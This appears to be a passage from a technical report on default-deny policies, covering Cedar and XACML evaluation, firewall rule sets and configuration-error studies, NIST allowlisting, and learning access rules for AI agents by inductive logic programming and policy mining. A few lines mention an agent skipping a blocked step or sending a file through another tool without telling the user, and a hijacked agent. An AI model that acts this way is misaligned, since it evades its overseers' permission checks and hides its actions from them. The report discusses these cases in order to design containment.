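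Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error during evaluation. According to a comment in its source code, the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist", though the developers debated other options. Ignoring a permit policy is cautious because it can only lead to more denials. But ignoring a forbid policy can let a matching permit policy allow a request that would otherwise have been denied, even though Cedar's default is always to deny.

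An example policy in Cedar's documentation forbids anyone but a resource's owner from acting on it if its "private" attribute is true. If an archive should have this attribute but nobody has set it, the test may evaluate to false, or it may raise an error that makes Cedar ignore the policy. In both cases the prohibition has no effect, and a broad permit policy opens the archive to everyone.

In Datalog, the usual remedy is to deny any request that lacks a safeguard, as in "deny if not approved". The same rule may fail in Cedar. If reading an absent "approved" attribute raises an error, Cedar skips a policy that forbids unapproved requests exactly when approval is missing. XACML's deny-overrides would return Indeterminate if the attribute were mandatory, and a deny-biased enforcement point would then block the request. A Cedar author can get the same protection by making approval a condition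 of the permit. If that condition is false or raises an error, the permit does not apply, and the engine denies the request unless another permit applies.

### Four requests compared

Suppose the office permits reading drafts and sharing any folder, but forbids deleting reports and sharing confidential folders. It has no rule about publishing, and nobody has recorded whether the archive is confidential. The table shows the result for each engine, assuming that denials override permissions in FAF and that, in Cedar, the missing confidentiality record makes the forbid policy either evaluate to false or produce an error. In first-order logic, permitting and forbidding the same action would be a contradiction, so the permission to share must be limited to folders that are not confidential.

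| Engine | Read drafts (a permit matches) | Delete reports (a deny matches) | Publish reports (nothing matches) | Share archive (the confidentiality mark is missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAF | permit | deny | deny if closed, permit if open | permit |
| First-order logic, as in Halpern and Weissman | permit | deny | undetermined | undetermined |
| FORGE | permit | deny | the deployment's default | permit |
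| XACML, deny-overrides | Permit | Deny | NotApplicable, so the enforcement point decides | Permit if the mark is optional, Indeterminate if it is mandatory |
| XACML, deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit if the mark is optional, Deny if it is mandatory |
| XACML, permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Cedar | permit | deny | deny | permit |

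## Default deny in firewalls

A *firewall* is a device or program that controls traffic between networks or computers, and its administrators must decide what happens to requests that no rule mentions. The standard advice is to block them, a policy called default deny. Network administrators have long experience with this policy, including measurements of how it goes wrong.

### First match in a packet filter

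Computers send data over a network in small units called packets, each with a header that carries addressing information. The most basic part of a firewall, the *packet filter*, decides whether to let each packet through by reading its header, not its content. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), the filter can use the sender's and receiver's addresses, the transport protocol, the ports and the direction of travel. A *port* is a number that usually identifies a service on the receiving computer, such as 80 for a web server or 25 for mail.

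Many firewalls compare a packet with their rules in order and apply the first one that matches. Suppose the office protects its network with five rules:

| Rule | From | To | Service | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.51.100.7 | any | any | deny |
| 2 | any | web server | port 80 | permit |
| 3 | any | mail server | port 25 | permit |
| 4 | office computers | any | any | permit |
| 5 | any | any | any | deny |

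Rule 1 blocks an outside address that has been probing the network. Rule 5 matches every packet that reaches it, so it sets the default. Changing its decision to "permit" turns default deny into default permit and leaves the other four rules as they were.

| Connection attempt | First match | If rule 5 denies | If rule 5 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer opens the website on port 80 | 2 | permit | permit |
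| 198.51.100.7 opens the website | 1 | deny | deny |
| A customer opens a new order form on port 8080 | 5 | deny | permit |
| A stranger tries to log in to the mail server on port 23 | 5 | deny | permit |
| A stranger opens the settings page of a new phone system | 5 | deny | permit |
| An infected office computer sends spam to an outside mail server | 4 | permit | permit |

Default deny falsely denies customers access to the order form and falsely permits the spam. Default permit lets customers reach the order form but exposes the mail server and the phone system. Neither default stops the spam, because rule 4 matches it before the default applies.

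Rule 5 would also block replies from the websites that office computers visit, since the replies come from outside. Firewalls with *stateful inspection* avoid this by keeping a table of open connections and letting through the packets that belong to them.

The order of the rules matters too. If rules 1 and 2 changed places, the prober could open the website. A rule is *shadowed* when earlier rules match every packet it could match. In an example from *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019), the fourth of five rules denies traffic from addresses ending in 15 to 45 to addresses ending in 25 to 30. For those destinations, the first rule denies senders up to 30 and the second accepts senders from 20 to 60. The fourth rule therefore never takes effect, and the firewall accepts traffic from senders 31 to 45. Policy engines that use deny-overrides don't have this problem.

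### Fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for default deny is the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965. It holds that a system should grant access only when someone has permitted it, rather than whenever nobody has excluded it. In a large system, people will not consider some objects properly, and it is safer if those objects stay inaccessible.

Default deny also rests on how people discover mistakes. If the firewall blocks the order form, customers complain and the administrator adds a rule. If it leaves the phone system exposed, the phones still work normally, so nobody in the office has reason to notice that a stranger could change the settings. Administrators therefore tend to correct missing permissions, while missing prohibitions can last until an attack or an audit.

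This reasoning works well for rules that somebody forgot to write, but less well for permissions that somebody wrote too broadly. Rule 4 is an explicit permission, so its mistake lets traffic through. Administrators may even come to favor such rules, because users complain when a permission is too narrow but not when it allows "any service".

### NIST's guidance

In their guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Scarfone and Hoffman recommend denying traffic by default in both directions because computers, protocols and applications keep changing. They note that organisations generally apply less strict policies to outgoing traffic, since most let their staff use a wide range of applications on millions of outside computers. They still advise blocking outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to the organisation. An agent's emails and web requests are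 mostly outgoing traffic, for which firewall practice relaxes default deny the most.

Blocking too much traffic can also harm a network. Some firewalls block all ICMP traffic, the messages that networks use for error reports and diagnostics. Scarfone and Hoffman warn that this often causes performance problems and makes faults harder to diagnose.

NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) applies the same default to software. An application whitelist, or allowlist, names the programs that may run on a computer. Under strict enforcement, the computer blocks every other program. One looser mode asks the user about unlisted programs, and another blocks only programs known to be bad.

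Whoever writes the list must also decide how to identify a program. A cryptographic hash identifies one exact version of a file, so the computer may block the program after a security update. Listing a trusted publisher avoids most of the work of updating hashes, but it also allows old versions of the publisher's programs that have known flaws. Listing a folder is easier still, but unless strict controls protect the folder, someone could put a malicious file there and it would be allowed to run.

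An allowlist works better when the software changes less often. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk computers with restricted functions, but consider them infeasible for many phones, whose users keep installing new applications. An agent that connects to changing tool servers resembles the phone in this respect.

The guide recommends starting in *audit mode*, which logs unlisted programs but lets them run. This reveals gaps in the list before they interrupt anyone's work. When NIST announced the guide, it advised monitoring again after fixing the problems, then enforcing the list gradually. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest enforcing the list on a few computers first. They also warn against building it from a computer that may be infected, because malware could end up on the list. Policies that a program learns from a monitoring period carry the same risk.

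NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy for software. NIST has proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, with separate guidelines for single agents and groups of agents.

### Errors in real rule sets

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, so there are few measurements of how well they follow this advice. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined 37 rule sets collected from Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001. Nine of the 12 kinds of error Wool looked for appeared in more than half the firewalls. Almost 80% had rules that let any service in from outside, and only one had just a single error.

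Wool (2010) repeated the exercise in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, checking 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 kinds of error. Of the rule sets, 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule allowing any service to any destination from at least some source, much like the office's rule 4. More than 80% allowed outgoing mail from over 256 addresses, although few organisations have that many mail servers. And 42% let in Microsoft's NetBIOS services, which several internet worms had used to spread.

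In all 36 errors, an administrator's own rule allowed the traffic, so a strict final rule would not have stopped any of it. The earlier study found fewer errors with better defaults. Check Point's version 4.1 switched off three broad permissions that earlier versions had switched on, and a new set-up wizard added two protective rules. The average number of errors fell from 9.63 to 7.17, about half the drop of five that Wool had thought possible, probably because firewalls upgraded from an older version kept their old rules, he suggested. The 2010 study, which left out errors caused by built-in settings, found no significant difference between software versions.

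Larger configurations had more errors. For Check Point firewalls, Wool measured complexity as

> FC = (rules × network interfaces) + network objects,

where an interface is a connection to a network and an object is a named address or group of addresses. The number of error types was roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10. A firewall with the median number of each component (79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects) has an FC of 888, which predicts about 14 of the 36 errors. At an FC of 10,000, the formula predicts 22. Wool recommends installing a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding more rules to the main one.

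The samples were small and not random. They came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, and Wool, who co-founded the company behind the audit software, acknowledges that this may have skewed the samples towards badly configured firewalls. Both studies also covered only excessive access, so they don't show how much legitimate traffic the firewalls blocked.

Rule sets also tend to grow. Scarfone and Hoffman describe a new firewall with rules only for outgoing user traffic and incoming mail, and expect it to have far more entries by the end of its first year. *Directed Security Policies* (2014) examined a university department's firewall with about 2,983 rules. The general rule protected internal computers from outside access, "but there are many exceptions".

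### From packets to tool calls

A packet header has a fixed format. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol, two 32-bit addresses, two 16-bit ports and an 8-bit protocol number allow 2¹⁰⁴ combinations. The administrator knows the possible values in advance and can divide them into ranges. A new application only produces a new combination of existing values, so Reiter's domain closure assumption holds for these fields. The assumption fails when an agent gets a new tool.

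Headers don't fully determine what traffic does. Instant messages can travel over port 80, which normally carries web pages, and encryption can hide the content from the firewall. *Application firewalls* examine more than headers, so they can, for example, let users download files over a file transfer connection but block the upload command.

With agents, a single permission can cover far more. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the setting `Bash(python:*)`, which pre-approves any Python program a coding agent runs. That includes a program that tidies a spreadsheet, but also one that deletes a folder or sends it to a stranger. *AgentBouncer* (2026) addresses this by checking a running tool's individual network requests and its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. It can block a harmful request while the harmless parts of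 the same tool run continue.

An agent can reach the same result through several tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists browsing tools, web clients, shell commands and the programs in add-on "skills" as ways for an agent to reach the network. A rule that blocks the email tool doesn't stop the agent from sending the same file with a shell command. A network filter can cover all these routes, but it can't separate messages to a colleague from messages to an attacker if both use the same messaging service. The paper therefore also recommends filtering at the application level, for example by limiting which accounts a skill may contact.

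An action's history also matters more for agents than for firewalls. A stateful firewall's connection table holds little more than addresses, ports and the stage of each connection. Palumbo and colleagues use an event graph, which holds far more, to trace where an agent's data came from.

### Firewall practices worth keeping for agents

Under default deny, somebody has to notice wrongful refusals. Customers complain about a broken order form, but an agent may skip the blocked step or try another tool without telling the user. The engine should log every denial, and a person should review the log. Some firewall administrators don't log blocked incoming traffic because strangers probe their networks so often. But an agent's denied requests come from inside the organisation, so they are more likely to point to a missing permission or a hijacked agent. Scarfone and Hoffman also recommend regularly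 reviewing who changed the rules and under what circumstances, and adding a comment to each rule to explain its purpose.

Introducing rules in stages also makes sense for agents, but audit mode doesn't prevent harm. If the agent deletes the archive during the trial, the log will only record the deletion. The office could run the trial on copies of its folders, then enforce the rules for one agent before extending them to the others.

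Broad exceptions need the closest attention. Kapner and colleagues found that 67 of 2,660 public coding-agent set-ups (2.5%) gave broad approval to run commands or programs in their settings. Including similar approvals in skills brought the total to 165 (6.2%). These shares are much lower than Wool's, but many of the set-ups had no settings files. Among the 533 that had settings or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events), 12.6% had broad approvals in their settings. Public files may also omit permissions that people grant on their own machines.

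Reviewers need to know how the engine interprets a rule before they call the rule too broad. Kapner and colleagues' scanner and a separate checking program both flagged approvals for the file-search command `find` because `find` can run other programs. The flags were mistaken, since Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from automatic approval. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

Automated systems can also create broad exceptions. When no preset rule covers a request, *AgentBouncer* sends it to a language model, which can extend its approval of one file to everything in that file's folder. This avoids repeated checks but also approves files the model never checked.

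*Aletheia* (2026) tests for excess permissions in the instruction files that coding agents read in a software project. It removes one requested permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. It detected all 314 malicious instruction files in its test and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. The results of such a test depend on the choice of tasks, since a permission that one task doesn't need may be essential to another.

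## How rule learners treat actions missing from their examples

Administrators write most firewall rules by hand, and the default decision covers whatever they leave out. When a program learns the rules from a log, missing actions matter earlier, while the program is choosing rules. It judges a candidate rule, such as "the agent may read any folder", by counting the rule's successes and mistakes, but many of the requests that the rule would permit never appeared in the log. How the program counts those requests largely determines which rules it learns.

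### The inductive logic programming task

*Inductive logic programming* is the branch of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define its most common form. A learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It then searches for a *hypothesis* H, a set of rules that meets two conditions:

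H is *complete* if B and H together entail every example in E⁺, and *consistent* if they entail no example in E⁻.

In the office, the target predicate is "permitted". E⁺ contains the five logged permissions and E⁻ the two logged denials. B describes the folders. Suppose it records that drafts and reports are working folders and that personnel is confidential. The hypothesis "permit everything" is complete but inconsistent, because it entails permission to read personnel and to delete reports. A list of the five logged permissions is both complete and consistent.

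Many other policies also pass, because neither condition applies to the 13 unseen requests. H may permit or refuse each one, so 2¹³ = 8,192 sets of permissions fit the log, and only one of them matches what the manager wants. Lisi (2010) notes in *Inductive Logic Programming in Databases* that the consistency condition drops out when there are no negative examples. If the office's log had no denials, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets would fit, including "permit everything".

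The learner chooses among these candidates using its *inductive bias*, its assumptions about which rules are possible and which are preferable. Users set some of this bias when they configure the learner, typically by listing the relations that may appear in a rule and limiting how many conditions it can have. If nobody includes "working folder" in the background knowledge, most learners cannot write a rule about working folders. They have to name folders one by one or generalise to all of them, and that choice determines whether the agent may read the budget, even though the person who set up the learner may never have considered it.

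Since real logs contain mistakes, most systems relax the two conditions and look for rules that match many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a widely used learner, by default scores a rule by subtracting the number of negative examples it matches from the number of positive ones. The rule "read any folder" matches two logged permissions and one logged denial, so it scores +1. Its score falls if the learner also treats requests that nobody made as denials.

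### Absent requests as negative examples

Under the closed world assumption, FOIL, one of the best-known rule learners, labels every combination of names negative unless it appears among the positive examples. Users can list negative examples explicitly instead, but *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) describes the closed world assumption as "the more usual case". In one example from the paper, FOIL learns which nodes in a nine-node network can reach which others. The user supplies the pairs that are connected by some path, and FOIL labels the rest of the 81 pairs negative. These labels are correct because the user knows the whole network.

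The office log is not complete in this way. The same method produces 15 negative examples from its 20 requests, and three of them are wrong: reading the budget, reading the archive and deleting drafts. "Read any folder" now matches two positives and three negatives, so its score in Aleph would fall to −1. But the manager would allow two of those three requests, so the rule is right about four of the five folders.

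FOIL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. To compare conditions, it uses a measure of information:

> I = −log₂(p / (p + n))
>
> gain = p′ × (I before − I after)

Here p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the unfinished rule matches, and p′ is the number of positives that still match after the new condition is added. I is the number of bits needed to signal that an example is positive, and it reaches zero when only positives match. In one step of Quinlan's network example, the rule matches 18 positives and 54 negatives, so I is 2 bits. A condition that removes every negative has a gain of 20 if it keeps ten positives and 12 if it keeps six, so FOIL picks the one that keeps ten.

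The office example also starts at 2 bits, with 5 positives and 15 negatives. The condition "the operation is read" leaves 2 positives and 3 negatives, for a gain of about 1.4. "The folder is a working folder" leaves 5 positives and 3 negatives, for a gain of about 6.6, so FOIL would choose it first. FOIL would then add conditions until no negatives matched, and end with rules equivalent to "read or edit working folders" and "share reports", which together permit exactly the five logged requests.

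Closed world labelling makes each of the remaining 15 requests a negative example, so any complete and consistent hypothesis must permit the same five requests. This reduces the 8,192 candidates to one, which permits only those five and wrongly denies three others.

The rules can still generalise to things that did not exist during training. Quinlan designed FOIL to find definitions that also apply to new names, such as the nodes of another network. If the office creates a folder called proposals and marks it as a working folder, the learned rules let the agent read it, whereas a list of five permissions would not. Oddly, the agent can then read a folder that did not exist when the learner ran, but not the budget, which did exist and which the manager would have allowed.

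Closed world labelling favours narrow rules, which is cautious when the learner's target is "permitted", because a permit rule that is too narrow causes false denials. When the target is "forbidden", a rule that is too narrow can let the agent take actions it should not, such as sharing the personnel folder. Suppose the two logged denials are the positive examples of "forbidden" and the other 18 requests are negatives. The learner would reject the sensible rule "forbid everything in personnel" because it matches one positive and three negatives, even though the manager would refuse all four requests.

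### Learning from permissions alone

A learner can also leave absent requests unlabelled and penalise rules for being too general. Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data*, starts from a result that Gold published in 1967 about learning grammars. With positive examples alone, at least two hypotheses always fit: one that accepts everything and one that accepts only the examples. Muggleton looks for a compromise between them by using Bayes' theorem to estimate how probable each hypothesis is, given the examples:

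> ln p(H | E) = m ln(1 / g(H)) − sz(H) + a constant

In this formula, m is the number of examples and g(H) is the *generality* of H, the probability that H accepts a randomly chosen case. The size sz(H) is larger for hypotheses with lower prior probability, which in practice are longer. The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of the truly positive cases. If the manager permitted nearly everything, a random sample of permitted requests would be varied, so a log full of similar requests is evidence for a narrower policy.

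Muggleton built this score into version 4.2 of Progol, a learner introduced in *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton 1995). Progol roughly measures size by counting the atoms in the rules. For the office, with all 20 requests equally likely, the formula gives the following scores, leaving out the constant.

| Policy | Generality | Size | Score | False permits | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
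| The five logged permissions | 5/20 | 5 | 1.9 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Do anything in a working folder | 8/20 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Read anything, edit working folders, share reports | 8/20 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Permit everything | 20/20 | 1 | −1.0 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 8 |

Of these four policies, "do anything in a working folder" scores highest. It lets the agent delete reports, which the manager explicitly refused, but a learner that uses only permissions ignores that refusal. The policy with the fewest errors, in the third row, is just as general but scores lower because it has more atoms.

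As a log grows, a general rule can outscore a list of the logged permissions and later fall behind it. An office might have 100 folders and four operations, which makes 400 equally likely requests. If the log contains permissions to read 40 different folders, once each, the list scores 40 ln 10 − 40, or about 52.1, and "read any folder" scores 40 ln 4 − 1, or about 54.5, so the general rule wins. If the log then grows to 80 entries without adding a new folder, the list scores 144.2 and the general rule 109.9. The evidence against permission to read the other 60 folders grows with each entry that doesn't include them.

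This inference is sound if the log is a random sample of permitted requests. But an agent that handles the same 40 clients every week will produce the same log whether or not it is allowed to read the other folders. The score then counts the agent's routine as evidence of what the manager would refuse.

Muggleton proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from positive examples alone reduces accuracy only slightly. The expected error after m examples is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m, compared with (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m for a similar learner that also receives negative examples. With 100 examples, these bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%. The proof assumes random sampling and that no hypothesis accepts more than half of all cases, weighted by how often they occur. Its error measure treats false permits and false denials equally and weights each error by how often the case occurs. A policy that wrongly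 lets the agent delete the archive would therefore have almost no measured error if the agent rarely tried to.

Muggleton tested Progol on animal classification, illegal chess positions and English grammar, with up to 1,280 training examples. Accuracy was similar with and without negative examples. Progol needed fewer examples in the animal and grammar tests when all were positive, but did better in the chess test with a mix of positive and negative examples. Only about 4 in 10,000 randomly generated sentences were grammatical, so Muggleton adjusted the distribution to make half of them grammatical.

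Progol estimates how general a hypothesis is by generating random cases and counting how many the hypothesis accepts. It therefore penalizes a broad rule for how many missing requests it accepts, without labelling any of them false. Suppose the examples include no request to read the budget folder. Accepting that request makes the rule "read any folder" slightly more general in Progol, whereas FOIL labels the request false and treats accepting it as a mistake the rule has to avoid.

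### Assuming that part of the log is complete

People who build large knowledge bases face the same problem. These databases contain millions of facts about people, places and organisations, but hardly any negative statements, and many true facts are missing. In *AMIE*, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues wanted to learn rules that predict the missing facts, but closed world labelling counts every new prediction as a mistake. They instead make the *partial completeness assumption*, which says that if the database contains at least one value of a relation for some subject, it contains all of them. For example, whoever entered a person's birthplace presumably didn't leave out another one.

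The assumption changes how one calculates a rule's *confidence*, the share of its predictions that are correct:

> standard confidence = predictions found in the database / all predictions
>
> partial completeness confidence = predictions found in the database / predictions about subjects with at least one recorded value

Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, use a small database of politicians to compare standard confidence with confidence under the partial completeness assumption. Their example rule correctly predicts the languages of two politicians, but the database lists no languages for a third, Angela Merkel. Standard confidence counts the prediction for Merkel as wrong and comes to 2/3, while confidence under partial completeness leaves her out and comes to 2/2. The assumption can also create false negatives. The database lists French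 but not English for Emmanuel Macron, so the learner treats "Macron speaks English" as false, although he does speak it. Ławrynowicz and colleagues consider the assumption sensible for relations with one value per subject, such as place of birth, and less sound for many-to-many relations such as friendship.

Permission is many-to-many, since one operation may be allowed on several folders and several operations may be allowed on one folder. Someone therefore has to choose whether the operation or the folder counts as the subject. If the operation is the subject, the learner assumes from one logged permission to read that the log contains every permission to read. If the folder is the subject, it assumes from one logged permission for reports that the log contains everything the agent may do with reports. The table compares these choices with using only the logged denials as negative examples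 and with labelling every absent request negative.

| Source of negative examples | Negatives | Wrong negatives | Confidence of "read any folder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged denials only | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Every absent request | 15 | 3 | 2/5 |
| Partial completeness by operation | 10 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Partial completeness by folder | 3 | 1 | 2/2 |

AMIE picks the subject that comes closer to having a single value. To measure this, it divides the number of distinct subjects by the number of facts, which gives 3/5 for operations and 2/5 for folders. It would therefore choose the operation, and "read any folder" would look as bad as it did under full closed world labelling. If it chose the folder instead, the rule would look perfect, because the log contains no permitted actions on personnel and the learner would ignore the rule's prediction for that folder.

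Partial completeness resembles the "windows of expertise" in locally closed databases, but here nobody has confirmed that the data inside the windows is complete. From two entries, AMIE would wrongly infer that the log is complete for reading.

Galárraga and colleagues ran AMIE on an older version of the knowledge base YAGO and checked its new predictions against a later version and Wikipedia. The partial completeness measure ranked rules better than standard confidence did. According to Ławrynowicz and colleagues, the rules' precision was 30% to 40%. Such rules may be useful to editors who will check each suggestion, but a permit rule with the same precision would be wrong about most of the new actions it allowed. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) still includes the partial completeness measure among four measures of rule quality.

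### Defaults with exceptions

The office policy "read anything, edit working folders, share reports" has one false permit, reading personnel, and the log contains a denial of that request. A learner that uses this denial can add an exception to the general rule, making it "read anything except personnel". The policy then has no false permits and one false denial, deleting drafts.

Some systems, such as FOLD-R++ (Wang and Gupta, 2021), specialise in rules of this form. FOLD-R++ first adds conditions to a rule to separate positive from negative examples. When no further condition helps, it swaps the positives and negatives among the examples the rule still matches and runs the same procedure on them. What it learns becomes the exception. In Wang and Gupta's illustration of an earlier version, two birds can fly, while a cat and a penguin cannot. The condition "is a bird" excludes the cat but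 not the penguin. After the swap, the penguin is the only positive example, and the learner finds the exception "is a penguin". It can swap again to find exceptions to exceptions.

Suppose the background knowledge about folders consists only of the confidential mark on personnel. From the three logged requests to read, such a learner could produce:

```
permitted(read, F) :- folder(F), not exception(F).
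exception(F) :- confidential(F).
```

These rules correctly permit reading the budget and the archive. If the background knowledge also included the working folders, the learner could separate the same three log entries with "read working folders" and no exception. Both versions fit the log, but the second does not permit reading the budget or the archive. If the learner had received closed world negatives, it would have had to exclude those two folders either way.

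Because the exception relies on negation as failure, it protects only folders that someone has marked. The learner also needs refusals in its examples to produce exceptions, and it would have no basis for this one without the logged denial of reading the personnel folder.

Wang and Gupta's learner adds conditions to a rule until the ratio of negative to positive examples it matches is within a limit set by the user, then looks for exceptions. On a dataset of census records, the learner produced hundreds of rules in about ten minutes with a limit of 0. With a limit of 0.5, it produced 13 rules in about ten seconds, and an administrator can check a policy of that size much more easily.

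ILASP and FastLAS learn *answer set programs*, a more expressive kind of logic program that can have one, several or no models, called answer sets. These programs may contain the circular pair of rules that stratified Datalog excludes, in which an action is permitted unless forbidden and forbidden unless permitted. Each request can then be either permitted or forbidden, so the 20 office requests produce 2²⁰ answer sets, more than a million. Cropper and Dumančić distinguish *brave* learners, which require at least one answer set to agree with the examples, from *cautious* learners, which require all of them to. A brave learner could accept the circular pair as a complete explanation of the office log because one answer set contains exactly the right decisions, but a cautious learner would reject it because the pair leaves open even the requests that the manager has already decided.

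### Closed worlds in training and in answering

The closed world assumption can affect a learned policy at two points. During training, it determines whether a request missing from the data counts as a negative example. When the policy is in use, it determines what happens to a request that no rule matches. These two choices can be made independently.

*A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) points out that standard training draws negative examples both from statements that contradict the knowledge base and from those it leaves undetermined. The model therefore learns to reject unknown statements just as it rejects false ones.

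*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives a language model the same facts and rule several times and changes only the instructions for statements that the model cannot derive. In an example about cloud deployment, the correct answer for one such statement is "unknown" under the open world assumption and "false" under a closed world instruction. Under a locally closed world instruction, the answer depends on a list of relations for which the facts are complete.

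The table below shows both choices applied to the office. When the engine treats unmatched requests as unknown, it keeps the two logged denials as deny rules.

| Absent requests in training | Rules learned | Unmatched requests denied | Unmatched requests left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | Read or edit working folders, share reports | 0 false permits, 3 false denials | 13 unknown, of which the manager would allow 3 |
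| No evidence either way | Read anything except personnel, edit working folders, share reports | 0 false permits, 1 false denial | 11 unknown, of which the manager would allow 1 |

If the engine instead permitted every unmatched request except the two logged denials, the learned permit rules would have no effect, and both policies would make the same 10 false permits as the deny list alone.

The second row looks better partly because the learner happened to generalise well. The rule "do anything in a working folder" also fits the five permissions, and with a deny rule for deleting reports it fits the whole log. It would let the agent share drafts whether unmatched requests are denied or left unknown, because sharing drafts matches the rule. Leaving unmatched requests unknown therefore lets a person correct a policy that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad.

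An administrator can change the answering choice with a single setting, but changing the training choice means running the learner again. The training choice can also be hard to infer from the rules. "Read working folders" may reflect a restriction the manager wanted, or the learner may have rejected a broader rule because nobody had asked to read the budget. The problem is worse if the learner turns closed world negatives into deny rules. If the manager later permits reading the budget, an engine with deny-overrides will still block access because of a prohibition nobody chose.

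Neither set of rules matches the new operation, publish, so at first only the answering choice matters. If the office then retrains the policy with closed world labelling before anyone has published a folder, the labelling choice matters too, because the learner receives five more negative examples, one of which is wrong.

### Learned policies for vehicles and other autonomous systems

Bertino, Russo and colleagues have applied these methods to machines that need to adjust their own policies. Their framework, proposed in *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, is for devices such as vehicles and drones that belong to different organisations and work together. A grammar defines which policies a device can write. ILASP then learns which of these are acceptable in a given situation, using examples of valid and invalid policies. The framework monitors the effects of each decision and learns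 again if the system misses its goals or its circumstances change.

In one application, a policy determines whether a self-driving vehicle should accept a requested driving task, based on environmental conditions and the levels of autonomy that apply to the vehicle, the region and the task. Bertino and colleagues report that when the policies were complex, the logic-based learner reached higher accuracy with fewer examples than simpler statistical methods.

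Bertino and colleagues also tried to recover XACML policies from a public set of requests and decisions. The learner found some correct rules, but others were too specific, too broad or meaningless. To illustrate the risk of overly broad rules, they describe an organisation with many database administrators, only a few of whom appear in the log with a certain permission. Granting the permission to everyone in that role would be risky. Closed world labelling would count the other administrators as negative examples and probably block the rule, even if they had simply never needed the permission. Bertino and colleagues suggest using the number of administrators who received the permission to weight the examples or to attach a confidence value to the learned policy. They also suggest requiring each rule to specify whom or what it applies to.

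In one of the meaningless rules, the learner had used "NotApplicable", XACML's result for requests that match no policy, as the decision. Bertino and colleagues recommend removing such entries before training, which leaves those requests out of the learner's examples. Relabelling the entries as denials would instead apply the closed world assumption.

Logical rules can also describe an agent that learned by trial and error. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) observe trained agents and learn answer set rules that summarise when they choose each action. Their *activation rate* measures how well the rules match an agent's behaviour, and other measures show which features of a situation matter and how far two sets of rules differ. The researchers used these measures to follow how agents changed during training and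 whether several agents converged on similar behaviour.

These rules describe what an agent does, so a high activation rate is not evidence that its actions are acceptable. An office that used them as a permit list would approve the agent's mistakes along with its useful work, and would refuse harmless actions that the agent had never had a reason to take. To learn a permission policy from the same observations, someone would first have to label which of the agent's actions were acceptable.

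## Learning access rules from incomplete logs

Many organisations hold years of access logs, and researchers have built programs that turn such logs into rules. Most of these programs write rules for *attribute-based access control*, in which a rule refers to attributes of users and resources, such as a person's department or a file's type, instead of naming each user and resource. For example, a university can let anyone who teaches a course add scores to that course's gradebook, and the rule still works when the teachers change. Writing such rules by hand is slow and expensive, so *policy mining* programs produce a first draft automatically. They take a record of permissions and a table of attributes, and return a short list of rules that reproduces the record.

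In *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, Xu and Stoller (2013) presented what they believed to be the first miner for such policies. It took as input a full access control list, which names every operation that each user may perform on each resource. Anything missing from such a list is forbidden, so the closed world assumption holds. The mined rules had to grant exactly the listed permissions, and the program discarded any rule that granted even one more. One rule per entry would always meet this requirement, so the difficulty is finding a much shorter policy. Xu and Stoller proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method finds the best policy quickly in every case, so miners rely on heuristics.

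A request missing from a log may be forbidden, or it may never have been made. The logged permissions are a lower bound on what people may do, so a miner that works from a log must be able to grant permissions that the log doesn't contain. These *over-assignments* can be correct. In the office, the rule "read any folder except personnel" has two over-assignments, the budget and the archive, and the manager would allow both. An *under-assignment* is a logged permission that the mined rules omit. Omitting it can be useful if the original permission was an error.

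### From one request to a rule

In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2018), first presented in 2014, Xu and Stoller adapted their program to logs. The log in their worked example has three entries. A lecturer added scores to a course's gradebook and read scores there, and a student who helps teach the course added scores. The original rule, which the program doesn't receive, lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook.

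The program starts with a *seed*, a logged request that no rule covers yet. Here it picks the lecturer's request to add scores. It then looks for relationships between the lecturer and the gradebook, and finds that they belong to the same department and that the lecturer teaches the gradebook's course.

Next, the program writes a narrow rule that lists specific values, such as the course number, and generalises it by replacing some of those values with relationships. "The course is CS601" becomes "the course is one that the user teaches", so the rule also fits other courses. The seed produces two candidate rules. One lets lecturers and students who teach the course add scores, and the other lets only lecturers who teach it add and read them.

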